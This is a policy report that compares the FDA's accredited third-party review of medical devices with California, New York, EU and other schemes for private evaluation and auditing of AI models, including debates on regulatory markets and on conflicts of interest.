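# Accredited Third-Party Review of AI Safety: Evidence from Medical Device Programs

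## How third-party review of medical devices works

In third-party review, a public authority lets a private organization examine a product in its place. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has handled part of its caseload this way since 1996. The maker of an eligible device can submit its application to a private reviewer instead of the FDA. The FDA must have accredited the reviewer, which means formally finding it competent and independent enough for the work. The reviewer studies the application and recommends a decision, and the FDA then decides. A separate program, begun in the 2000s, lets accredited organizations inspect some device factories.

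In 2026, US states began to write laws under which private evaluators assess artificial intelligence (AI) models. The medical device programs provide evidence on how that kind of delegation turns out, but the evidence is easy to misread because a device reviewer's job is narrower than the word "review" suggests.

### Three risk classes

The scrutiny a device gets depends on its risk. The FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* reports about 1,700 generic device types, each in one of three classes.

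Class I holds the lowest-risk device types, such as bandages and nonelectric wheelchairs (Miller, Blanks and Yagi, *The 510(k) Third Party Review Program*, 2023). Their makers must follow the general controls that apply to nearly all devices, such as registering the factory and reporting injuries. Class II holds types of moderate risk, such as MRI scanners and infusion pumps. These are also subject to special controls, such as performance standards or labeling requirements, which the FDA usually writes for the particular type. Class III holds pacemakers and other devices that sustain life or could do serious harm. Their makers need premarket approval, the most demanding route to market, and must submit clinical trial data.

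According to the FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, the 1976 law that created the classes puts any type of device that was not already on the market into class III by default, however harmless it is. A manufacturer with an ordinary new product therefore has a strong reason to show that the product belongs to an existing type.

### The 510(k) submission

The usual way to show this is a 510(k) submission, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In it, the manufacturer argues that its device is as safe and effective as a predicate, a device already legally sold in the US. If the FDA accepts the argument, it finds the new device substantially equivalent (SE) to the predicate, and the manufacturer may sell it. The other possible finding is not substantially equivalent (NSE).

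To pass, the new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. It must also either share the predicate's technological characteristics or, according to Miller and colleagues, differ only in ways that raise no questions about safety or efficacy. If the characteristics differ, the FDA usually asks for performance data. Deciding how much difference is too much has required judgment from the start. The House committee that reported on the 1976 law wanted "substantially equivalent" to cover more than identical devices, but not every device with the same purpose. The FDA's 1986 memorandum *Premarket Notification Review Program* quotes that passage of the committee's report as guidance for staff.

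According to the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), an SE finding puts the new device in the same class as its predicate, with the same requirements, while an NSE finding puts it in class III. This is why the law describes the outside reviewer's job as recommending a device's "initial classification", which in practice means recommending SE or NSE.

The FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year by this route, about 99 percent of its device reviews by Miller and colleagues' count. The reviewer decides whether each device is as safe as one the FDA already allows, and doesn't have to establish its safety from first principles. This makes the work much easier to delegate to an outsider.

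A disposable surgical mask, a class II device, is among the simplest cases. The manufacturer picks an earlier mask as the predicate, then writes a file that describes both masks, states what the new one is for, and reports tests of properties such as filtration and fluid resistance. The average 510(k) is about 35 pages long, according to the FDA's *Content of a 510(k)*. If the submission succeeds, the FDA sends the manufacturer a letter like the one it sent Azur Medical Company on March 19, 2024, which found the company's surgical mask substantially equivalent to legally marketed predicates (FDA, 2024).

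Getting an FDA decision on even a simple device can take months. In one case that went straight to the agency, the FDA received the file for a disposable face mask on August 25, 2020, and accepted it for review two weeks later. On October 22 it put the file on hold, which stopped the review until the manufacturer supplied more information. The manufacturer responded on February 8, 2021. The first round of FDA review took 58 days, and the wait for the manufacturer took 109. The agency's targets don't count time spent waiting for the manufacturer. In its draft commitments to industry for fiscal years 2028 to 2032, the FDA promises to decide 95 percent of 510(k) submissions within 90 "FDA days", meaning days on which the file is with the agency.

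### From pilot to section 523

The FDA began delegating reviews before Congress told it to, opening a voluntary pilot on August 1, 1996 that covered 30 class II devices and every class I device that still needed a 510(k). The Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of November 21, 1997 expanded the pilot and wrote it into law as section 523 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Both dates come from *510(k) Third Party Review Program and Third Party Emergency Use Authorization (EUA)* (2024), the FDA's current guidance for reviewers and manufacturers. The program's stated purpose is to free FDA staff for riskier and more complex devices and to give manufacturers of simpler ones an alternative that may be faster.

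Congress originally set the program to expire after it met one of two targets. According to the amendment notes in *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, the program's authority would have ended five years after the government reported that at least two accredited reviewers were available for at least 60 percent of 510(k) submissions, or four years after it reported that the FDA had ruled on outside recommendations for at least 35 percent of eligible devices, whichever came first. In 2002 Congress replaced both targets with a fixed end date in 2007, and it has kept renewing the program since. The 1997 Act also told the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to study how far the use of outside reviewers had helped the FDA and how far it had "promoted actions which are contrary to the purposes" of the law.

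Three later rounds of amendment matter here:

- In 2012 Congress limited each accreditation to three years and required the FDA to publish criteria for renewing it.
- In 2017 it told the FDA to issue guidance on the factors, starting with risk, that decide which class I and class II device types outsiders may review.
- In 2022 it changed only the end date. This took three separate laws between September and December, the last of which moved the date to October 1, 2027.

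Congress has tended to renew the third-party review program in the same laws that renew the FDA's power to collect user fees from device makers. That power expires on September 30, 2027, and the FDA (2026) has announced a public meeting on proposals for the following five years. The draft commitments keep third-party review and restate the goal of ending routine re-review, in which the FDA repeats work that an outside reviewer has already done. The FDA made the same commitment in the 2017 and 2022 renewals, so it has presumably not yet met it.

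Section 523 uses the term "accredited persons". The FDA now prefers "recognition" to "accreditation", but the terms mean the same thing.

### One submission, four stages

Suppose the mask's manufacturer chooses third-party review, for which most surgical masks are eligible, according to the FDA's *510(k) Third Party Review Program*. The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report*, which the agency updates quarterly, divides the process that follows into four stages, A to D.

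In Stage A, the reviewer first confirms that the device type is eligible and that it has the expertise to judge it. It then puts a product specialist in charge of the file. If the reviewer has never handled this type of device, it first asks the FDA what the agency currently expects. The FDA aims for its specialists to answer such questions within seven days of getting them. The product specialist checks that the file is complete and reads it against the same criteria that FDA staff would use. For the mask, that means comparing it with the predicate, looking up recalls and injury reports for similar masks, and asking the manufacturer for whatever is missing. Someone who has taken no part in the review so far then checks the specialist's work. Finally, the reviewer sends the FDA the manufacturer's file, its own review, and a recommendation of SE or NSE.

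In stage B, the FDA checks whether this package contains everything it needs to decide. Often it does, and the FDA makes its decision. If not, the FDA asks for more information and puts the submission on hold.

In stage C, the submission is on hold while the FDA sends its questions to the reviewer, who takes them to the manufacturer and returns the answers, with an updated review where necessary. The FDA wants these exchanges to go through the reviewer so that direct conversations between the agency and the manufacturer do not undercut the reviewer's role. In stage D, the FDA reads the new material and makes its final decision.

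By law the FDA has 30 days to decide after it receives a recommendation. By the agency's way of counting, the clock runs in stages B and D and stops in stage C. In fiscal year 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025, the FDA met the limit for 77 percent of submissions. The time went as follows:

| Part of the process, fiscal 2025 | Average days | Median days |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's initial review (stage A) | 74 | 52 |
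| Hold (stage C) | 20 | 0 |
| FDA review (stages B and D) | 35 | 27 |
| Whole process | 128 | 108 |

Stage A takes up most of the time, though its total includes the days the manufacturer spends fixing its own file. The median hold of zero means that at least half of the submissions never entered stage C. The averages for a recent year also tend to rise in later reports. An earlier edition of the FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report*, with data to the end of September 2025, gave an average of 113 days for the whole process, compared with 128 now, probably because the slowest files were still open. Ten of the year's 67 submissions were still waiting for a decision at the end of December, so the 128-day average may still change.

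### Who chooses, who pays and who decides

The manufacturer chooses its reviewer from a panel of at least two accredited organizations, which Section 523 requires the FDA to offer. It pays the reviewer a price they negotiate and owes the FDA no user fee for that submission. This arrangement creates a conflict of interest. Rules in the U.S. Code on ownership, affiliation and disclosure are meant to limit it, and the FDA also tells reviewers not to act as consultants to the companies whose submissions they review. A manufacturer can instead submit directly to the FDA and pay the user fee.

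Two of the seven review organizations named in the FDA's latest report, Regulatory Technology Services and Third Party Review Group, handled 65 of the 67 submissions accepted in fiscal 2025. There used to be more organizations to choose from. Rechen (2009), in *510(k) Third Party Reviews*, a training presentation for manufacturers, listed eleven, including well-known testing and standards bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories and the British Standards Institution.

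The reviewer only makes a recommendation, and the FDA decides. The FDA can reach the opposite finding if it explains its reasons in detail to both the reviewer and the manufacturer. Over fiscal years 2023 to 2025, the FDA cleared 173 devices that reviewers had recommended as substantially equivalent (SE) and found seven other devices with the same recommendation not substantially equivalent (NSE). In the European Union, private "notified bodies" make the decision themselves.

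The FDA has also hired an outside reviewer itself. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it received a large number of requests for emergency authorization of diagnostic tests and contracted with an outside organization to review more than a hundred of them. The FDA notes that this organization was not one of its accredited 510(k) reviewers. Under this model, the FDA, not the manufacturer, picks the reviewer and generally decides which files to send it. As in the accredited 510(k) program, the FDA makes the final decision.

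### Testing, review, inspection and accreditation

Third-party review is one of four jobs that people often confuse, partly because the same company may do more than one. The mask example helps distinguish them.

Testing means measuring the product itself. For example, a laboratory might measure how well a sample of masks filters. The FDA runs a separate voluntary scheme to accredit such laboratories. It says the aim is for staff who read the results to need fewer questions answered about the methods. The AI counterpart is running evaluations on a model, for example to see whether it can help someone break into a computer network.

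Under section 523, a third-party reviewer judges the evidence in the manufacturer's file, including the laboratory's results. The reviewer works from documents and has to detect any bad or dishonest tests from them. The AI counterpart is an outside assessment of the safety report a developer has written about its own model.

Inspection means visiting the factory to check whether the company designs and makes its masks under the controls that the quality rules require. According to the FDA's *510k Frequently Asked Questions*, manufacturers do not need an inspection before 510(k) clearance, though an inspector may visit at any time. The AI counterpart is an audit of the developer's practices, such as how it protects its models from theft and whether it follows its own safety procedures.

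Accreditation means judging the people who do the other three jobs. The FDA accredits 510(k) reviewers itself, mainly checking whether their staff and procedures can produce competent reviews and whether they have controls against conflicts of interest, as Rechen explained. The AI counterpart is government licensing of evaluators.

A finding about one of these jobs may not apply to another. An AI evaluator that runs its own tests on a model does work closer to the laboratory's than to the 510(k) reviewer's, so file reviewers' record, good or bad, is only indirect evidence of how well the evaluator will perform.

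## AI laws and bills that rely on private evaluators

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about private evaluators of AI. SB 813 provides for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a state agency designates as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Neither law requires AI companies to hire an evaluator. A bill in New York would require the largest developers to do so every year, and EU law requires outside assessment of some AI products.

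The American measures build on slightly older laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Each developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it handles serious risks. New York has a similar law. But as of July 2026 California had not enacted a requirement for independent audits of AI, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) noted in its analysis of SB 813.

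### SB 813 as enacted

The official text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes California's Government Operations Agency responsible for choosing IVOs. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish what applicants have to submit and the criteria for judging them. It must also have a procedure for suspending or ending a designation. The law sets no deadline for the agency to designate anyone.

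An organization applying to be an IVO has to describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and the agency judges whether the organization is fit to use them. This differs greatly from the device program, where the private reviewer applies the same criteria as FDA staff.

At a minimum, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and stays independent of the companies it assesses. The company under assessment may pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The procedure for removing an IVO must take account of six kinds of failing:

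- departures from appropriate standards
- material misstatements in its application, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
- poor documentation
- conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

Each IVO must report to the agency and the Legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers the IVO's standards and methods, changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence, and changes to the information in its application. SB 813 does not require anyone to publish what an IVO found about a particular model.

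A company may develop and deploy AI in California without engaging an IVO. If it commissions an audit, the legal benefit is small. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard "identified under this chapter" is relevant evidence but not conclusive. The wording refers to whether an audit took place, not to its results. It is also unclear which standards count. The agency must consider existing standards when it sets criteria for IVOs, but the law does not require it to write standards for AI systems, so courts may have to decide what "identified" means.

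Summaries of SB 813 are unreliable because the bill changed so much. GovBuddy's overview, marked as verified on September 15, 2026, describes a state commission that designates the IVOs, but the enacted text on the same page includes no such commission. CIO Dive reported that the law covers assessments of compliance with state law, but under one clause, an IVO need not do compliance audits.

### How SB 813 changed

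Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 on February 21, 2025, as a bill about occupational therapists' patient records, and later replaced the whole text with a plan for regulating AI. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) lists eight amended versions. The texts, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), differ most in who picks the private evaluators and how far their approval protects a company in court.

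| Version | Who designates the private bodies | What they do | Effect in lawsuits over harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI version, 2025 | Attorney General, for three years at a time | Certify models and applications, and withdraw certificates | Certification is a defense to liability |
| Amended version, 2025 | Attorney General | The same | Court presumes the developer of a certified model took reasonable care |
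| June 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency, on criteria from a new commission | Assess whether systems go well beyond legal minimums | No liability merely for failing a standard |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Assess risks, using methods described in their applications | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The 2025 versions called the private bodies multistakeholder regulatory organizations. To be designated, an organization had to show the Attorney General a plan for keeping risks acceptable. The plan had to address cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; malign persuasion; and models that act autonomously or escape their developer's control. The organization would then have certified individual models and applications, and decertified any that fell short.

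The first AI version made certification an affirmative defense, so a defendant who proved it would defeat the claim. In its 2025 analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, the Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity" from claims for personal injury and property damage. The committee read the text as protecting the developer of a certified model, companies that deployed it, and even its end users, unless their misconduct was intentional.

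McNerney agreed to a weaker version. Courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, but the injured person could have rebutted this with evidence. The protection now applied only to developers whose model was certified at the time of the injury. The committee's amendments also required the Attorney General to write conflict-of-interest rules, including reporting requirements on certifiers' boards, donors and revenue from certification. The committee approved the bill 10–0 on April 29, 2025, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

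The amendments of January 5, 2026 removed the presumption, renamed the private bodies IVOs, and moved the power to designate them from the Attorney General to a proposed California AI Standards and Safety Commission. The Senate passed that version 31–7 on January 27, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026).

By June the commission had a more ambitious job, which was to publish two levels of standard for AI systems. Ordinary auditors would have used the minimum standard to test whether a system met California law. IVOs, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called "effectively super-auditors", would have been able to use the advanced standard to judge whether a system went substantially beyond the law. The commission was to have seven members: two from AI businesses of different sizes, an academic, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers,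 and the Attorney General and the president of the state's accountancy board, or their designees.

The Legislature dropped the commission and its two levels of standard that summer. It also narrowed the definition of an audit. An earlier draft covered audits of whether an AI system met state law's minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The enacted definition covers audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs in order to comply. In the device programs, the comparable change would be a shift from reviewing the device toward inspecting the factory that makes it.

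The Assembly passed the final version 53–4, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Legislature Approves McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 37–0 on August 30, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It keeps the 2025 bill's idea that the state should vouch for private evaluators, but drops the certificate and nearly all of the legal benefit that came with it.

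### AB 1405 and the register of auditors

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California to be registered with the Government Operations Agency from January 1, 2029. The bill defines the term as SB 813 does. An evaluator that only measures what a model can do, such as whether it can help write malicious software, probably falls outside that definition and would not have to register.

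Registration is much weaker than accreditation because the agency does not determine whether the auditor is competent. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor supplies its contact details, the California laws it audits against, any certifications it holds, a description of its services of up to 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The agency publishes this information with a statement that the state does not endorse the auditor.

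The law does regulate how registered auditors behave. An auditor may not:

- audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence
- evaluate its own work, such as a control system it designed for the client
- assign someone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a job materially involving the subject of the audit
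- let anyone working on the audit seek or accept a job with the client while it is under way

A reasonable fee from the client does not count as a prohibited interest. An earlier version would have barred the auditor from accepting employment with the client for 12 months after an audit. In the enacted law, that ban ends when the individual's part in the audit ends. The earlier version also barred an audit if the client had employed the auditor at all in the preceding year, whereas under the enacted law it depends on what the person did there.

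After each audit, the auditor gives the client a signed report. The report must set out the results and the evidence for them, suggest remedies where appropriate, and state whether the client followed its own safety protocols, as far as the audit covered them. It must also disclose the audit's limits, including any material gaps in the auditor's access, which could make it harder to present a limited audit as a full one. The law does not require either party to publish the report or send it to the state, but the auditor must keep its records for at least 10 years.

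Members of the public can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do so. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. It must first give the auditor notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. Licensed accountants can meet the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing broke the law, it notifies the state accountancy board, which investigates.

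The register may be expensive for a small profession. The Government Operations Agency estimated in 2025 that running an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The law lets the agency charge annual fees up to its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors registered and fees covered the full estimate, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

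So California has set up a register before creating much demand for it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy nonprofit, told CIO Dive that she saw the two laws as a first step toward a system with "more required or expected audits".

### New York's bill for yearly verification

Under New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), the review would be compulsory. The bill, introduced on July 29, 2026 at the request of Assembly member Wright, went to the Committee on Science and Technology. It would require every large frontier developer to engage a "third party verifier" once a year to produce a report on four matters:

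1. Has the developer followed its own frontier AI framework?
2. Where is the framework too vague for anyone to tell?
3. Were the developer's redactions in its published documents lawful?
4. Do its statements about catastrophic risk, to the public or to government, conflict with the verifier's findings?

The verifier would therefore check whether the developer kept its own promises. It would not decide whether those promises are strict enough or whether a model is safe, so a developer with a modest framework could receive a clean report. The second and fourth questions limit this somewhat, because they would require the verifier to point out vague language and misleading public claims.

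The developer would have to give the verifier unredacted versions of its published documents, everything it has submitted to the state office that oversees frontier developers, and any other material reasonably necessary for the assessment. The developer would have to keep the full report for at least five years and let the office or the attorney general inspect it on request. The verifier would have to publish a summary, without trade secrets or security-sensitive details, within 60 days of finishing the assessment. The bill would also let state bodies withhold full reports requested under New York's public records law.

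The developer would choose the verifier, but could not make payment depend on the findings. Until the end of 2028, it could pick any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. By July 1, 2028, the state office would have to write rules for accrediting verifiers and revoking accreditation. A verifier would need experts in both corporate compliance and the safety of frontier models, and a way to handle conflicts of interest. The office could also bar a verifier's employees from working for a frontier developer for some time after they leave. From January 1, 2029, only accredited verifiers could do the yearly report.

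A good report would not give a developer a license or protection in court, but a bad one could lead to a lawsuit, because New York law already lets the attorney general seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework. Those penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill would extend them to developers that fail to comply with the verification rules.

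### Illinois, Congress and Virginia

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act also requires third-party audits. The federal Great American AI Act is a discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill, so it has no legal force.

Virginia has so far ordered only a study. A law in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which advises the state's lawmakers, to evaluate whether Virginia should develop a framework for IVOs. The IVOs would assess whether AI models and applications follow best practices for preventing "personal injury and property damage", the same harms addressed in the liability clause of the 2025 version of SB 813.

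The commission must consider how large the risks are, whether measurable indicators of risk exist, what standards and methods are already in use, what other states do, and what a framework would cost. If it favors a framework, it must also consider whether the state could license IVOs and whether the Virginia Information Technologies Agency or another body could run the scheme. The law requires the commission to report by November 1, 2026.

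### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024, whose rules take effect in stages, has separate arrangements for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose models.

For some high-risk systems, the Act relies on notified bodies, which EU states designate to certify products. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as software that screens job applicants, the maker checks its own compliance instead. A notified body is required when the AI is part of a product that already needs one under other EU law, as many medical devices do. One is also required for biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, if official technical standards do not exist or the maker has not fully applied them. A maker that has fully applied them can choose between a notified body and an internal check.

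The maker generally chooses the notified body and pays it. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority does the assessment instead. The notified body examines the maker's quality management system and technical file, and it can demand more evidence or run its own tests. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the maker can complete the remaining formalities and sell the system. No government official has to approve the decision. The national authority that designated the body can suspend or withdraw its status, and the European Commission can step in if the authority's country fails to act.

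General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, don't go through notified bodies. The Act requires developers of the most powerful ones to evaluate them for "systemic risk", meaning the risk of harm on a large scale. A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet this duty. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

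Signatories to the code commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models in addition to their own testing. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. The code describes the expertise and information security an evaluator needs but creates no accreditation, so the developer is the first to judge who qualifies. The Commission's AI Office supervises the result.

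### The designs compared

Unlike the 510(k) program, the two California laws and the New York bill give no public official the final decision on whether a model may be released. An evaluator reports on the company or the model, and the process ends there. Of the private evaluators compared here, only the EU's notified bodies control access to a market.

| | SB 813 (California, law) | AB 1405 (California, law) | A. 11636 (New York, bill) | Notified bodies (EU, law) | Code of practice (EU, voluntary) |
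|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is review compulsory?** | No | No, but auditors must register | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | For some high-risk systems | For signatories, with two exceptions |
| **Who chooses and pays?** | The client; the fee can't depend on the result | The client; a reasonable fee is allowed | The developer; the fee can't depend on the result | Usually the maker | The developer chooses; no set rule on payment |
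| **What does the evaluator check?** | Risks of an AI system or model | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance with the developer's own framework, and its public statements | Quality management and technical file | Systemic risks of the model |
| **Who decides?** | IVO gives its assessment; no official approval | Auditor reports to the client; no official approval | Verifier reports; attorney general can sue over violations | Notified body | Developer, under AI Office supervision |
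| **What does a pass bring?** | Possible evidence in court | No legal benefit | No legal benefit | A certificate needed for sale | Help in showing compliance with the AI Act |
| **Who can withdraw accreditation?** | Government Operations Agency | The same agency, by removal from the register | The state office | National authority, or the Commission if it fails to act | No accreditation exists |

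California's criteria for IVOs are not due until January 2028. New York's rules would follow in July 2028 if its bill passes, and California's register of auditors opens by January 2029. For the next year or more, there may be no work by officially accredited AI evaluators to study in either state.

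## Three views on who should review AI models

Policymakers, industry leaders and advocates in the US increasingly call for independent assessment of AI, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). They agree much less on who should do the assessing and who should make the final decision. Some would license private reviewers and let them compete for customers. Others would give the job to a public agency. A third group would have private evaluators gather the evidence and government set the standards or make the final decision.

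### Licensed private reviewers in competition

The fullest argument for delegation is the theory of regulatory markets. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, first set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

A later and longer version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), starts from two weaknesses in how governments regulate AI. The first is technical. Legislatures and agencies can require an AI system to be safe or unbiased, but they struggle to turn that requirement into a test. Governments have mostly hoped that industry standards bodies would do this for them. That creates the second weakness, a "democratic deficit", because people whom voters can't remove then make the choices about risk and fairness. The standards bodies haven't supplied much technical detail either. One international standard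 for managing AI calls for companies to set objectives such as fairness, but leaves them to work out what those objectives mean in practice.

Under a regulatory market, the government decides what regulation should achieve and private regulators work out how to achieve it. For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. A private regulator might require driving data from its client companies and use machine learning to spot dangerous behavior. Every car company would have to hire a licensed regulator, but it could choose which one and could switch. The government would track accidents and could suspend or revoke the license of a regulator whose clients' cars crashed too often.

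Hadfield and Clark want competition because they think regulation needs new technology as much as AI does. Investors could back several approaches at once, and engineers could leave AI companies to found regulators. They think government engineers would lack the incentives and support to invent such tools, even if agencies could afford to hire them. A private regulator could also seek licenses in many countries, each with its own goals, so an AI company might satisfy several governments through one regulator.

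The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency rather than on how well they protect the public, because each would have to meet the government's goals to keep its license. This is the most important step in the theory, and it works only if the government can tell when a regulator is failing. If it can't, the cheapest and most convenient regulator may be the most lenient one.

Measuring failure looks much harder for frontier models than for cars. Hadfield and Clark give the example of red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses, to check whether it could help someone make biological weapons. The government would set a date for licensing red-teaming companies and a deadline for developers to hire one. A panel of experts would judge whether each applicant's work gave high confidence that a model wouldn't help non-state groups produce certain toxins. The panel would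 keep re-examining license holders and add more specific requirements as it learned. Because officials can't wait to count biological attacks the way they count car accidents, the panel would have to judge the quality of the testing itself. That would require much of the expertise that government supposedly lacks.

Hadfield and Clark concede much of this. They expect governments to need more technical staff of their own, and they cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes as cases in which governments relied on others without watching them closely enough. They accept that private regulators might help their customers cheat. They answer that a government would find it easier to watch five or ten regulators than a thousand companies, and that rival regulators would have a reason to expose each other.

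They also accept that a market with only two or three AI companies could hardly support several competing regulators. This could be a serious problem for frontier AI, which has few developers. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of regulatory markets, leaves open how many regulators would appear and whether regulatory start-ups could survive or avoid being bought by the AI companies.

Staffing can also create conflicts of interest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also proposes licensed private bodies, expects at least some of their experts to come from frontier AI companies and perhaps still have a financial interest in those companies. Its suggested remedies include making staff sell such holdings, keeping recent industry employees off the bodies' boards, and capping the share of staff with industry experience.

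### From the theory to SB 813

California's IVOs are based on similar ideas. Senator Jerry McNerney argued for SB 813 by saying that independent experts and academics could nimbly adapt standards to new technology. His statement appears in the July 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which lists Fathom as the bill's sponsor. The Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter, argued that technical requirements written into a statute may be obsolete before they take effect. Another supporter, Omidyar Network, described a division of labor very close to Hadfield and Clark's, in which the state would set the desired outcomes and accredited experts would verify that AI systems achieved them.

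SB 813, as passed, is much weaker than Hadfield and Clark's plan, which would require companies to buy review and the government to set measurable goals. The law requires neither. If few companies use IVOs, or if IVOs do poor work, defenders of regulatory markets could fairly reply that California never tried a regulatory market.

### The case for delegating more device reviews

Miller and colleagues defend delegation on more practical grounds. They argue that the FDA has long struggled to hire and keep technical staff, partly because the Washington–Baltimore area is expensive and offers few industry jobs to move on to. Having third parties review more of the simpler 510(k) submissions would free staff for harder products, including devices that use AI.

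They admit that the third-party program has floundered, but they think more work would help to fix it. A reviewer with a guaranteed flow of submissions could recruit better people, keep them and give them more practice. Their proposals include:

- sending a minimum share of eligible devices, or whole categories such as face masks, to outside reviewers by default
- diverting submissions to outsiders automatically when the FDA's queue grows too long
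- letting outside reviewers use the FDA's internal training program
- making outside reviews binding for selected devices, unless the review process was defective

They would also limit delegation. The FDA might keep a minimum share of reviews in each category so that its own staff stayed experienced. It could take a category back if recalls or injury reports rose, and it could exclude some riskier class II devices, such as continuous ventilators, from the start.

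They suggest publishing figures on reviewers' speed and clearance rates (how often the submissions they review succeed) so that reviewers can compete on both. A high clearance rate could reflect careful preparation, but it could also attract manufacturers looking for an easy reviewer. They also suggest making reviewers' fees nonrefundable to reduce the temptation to lower standards.

Both groups favor private reviewers, but for nearly opposite kinds of work. Miller and colleagues want outsiders to review simple, familiar devices, relying mainly on written standards and less on their own judgment. Hadfield and Clark want private bodies to take on AI because adequate standards don't exist yet. So if outside reviewers have done well with surgical masks, that directly supports Miller and colleagues' argument but supports Hadfield and Clark's much less.

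### A public agency as the reviewer

The simplest argument for a public reviewer is that a private reviewer who wants a company's future business has a reason not to upset it. Some of the clearest statements of this worry come from supporters of private auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a plan led by Miles Brundage of the institute AVERI, warns that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate may end up "rubber stamping" those companies' work. The plan argues that forbidding payment that depends on the result, as SB 813 does, isn't enough, because the auditor may still fear losing the next contract or access to the next model.

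According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), AI safety claims still rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies selected. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, written by a supporter of SB 813, compares future AI auditors to accounting firms, but accounting firms can have conflicts of interest too. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, had paid its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, as Brundage and colleagues report. The firm was auditing arrangements it had helped to design, and it risked losing a large client.

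The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. If client payment corrupts private review, a company might cite a favorable assessment to customers or in court and be better off than with no review at all.

The second argument for a public agency is about power. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that a regulator has the most influence before a product goes on sale. A drug company can't market a drug without the FDA's approval, so it has a strong incentive to produce the evidence the agency asks for. Once the drug is in use, the FDA can still order studies or seek recalls, but its influence drops sharply. Large technology companies, by contrast, can treat fines as a routine expense.

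The AI Now Institute thinks this power also created much of what the public knows about drugs. Companies did the research because the FDA required it, and the agency turned their internal documents into public information. The FDA reviews whether a drug works as well as whether it is safe. AI policy has focused far less on benefits, so regulators often lack the evidence to say whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

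The AI Now Institute draws these lessons without taking a position on whether the US needs a new AI agency, but it collects statements from people who wanted one. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take the license away. Markus Anderljung and colleagues described a government license to deploy frontier models widely, and possibly to develop them. Neither proposal rules out private help, and Altman asked for independent audits in the same testimony.

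Moving review into an agency wouldn't remove industry money. The FDA pays for much of its review work with fees from the companies it regulates, and the AI Now Institute thinks the agency's duty to account to those companies for its budget gives them leverage. Still, these user fees differ in an important way from fees paid to a reviewer of the company's choosing, because a company can't take its next product to a competing agency.

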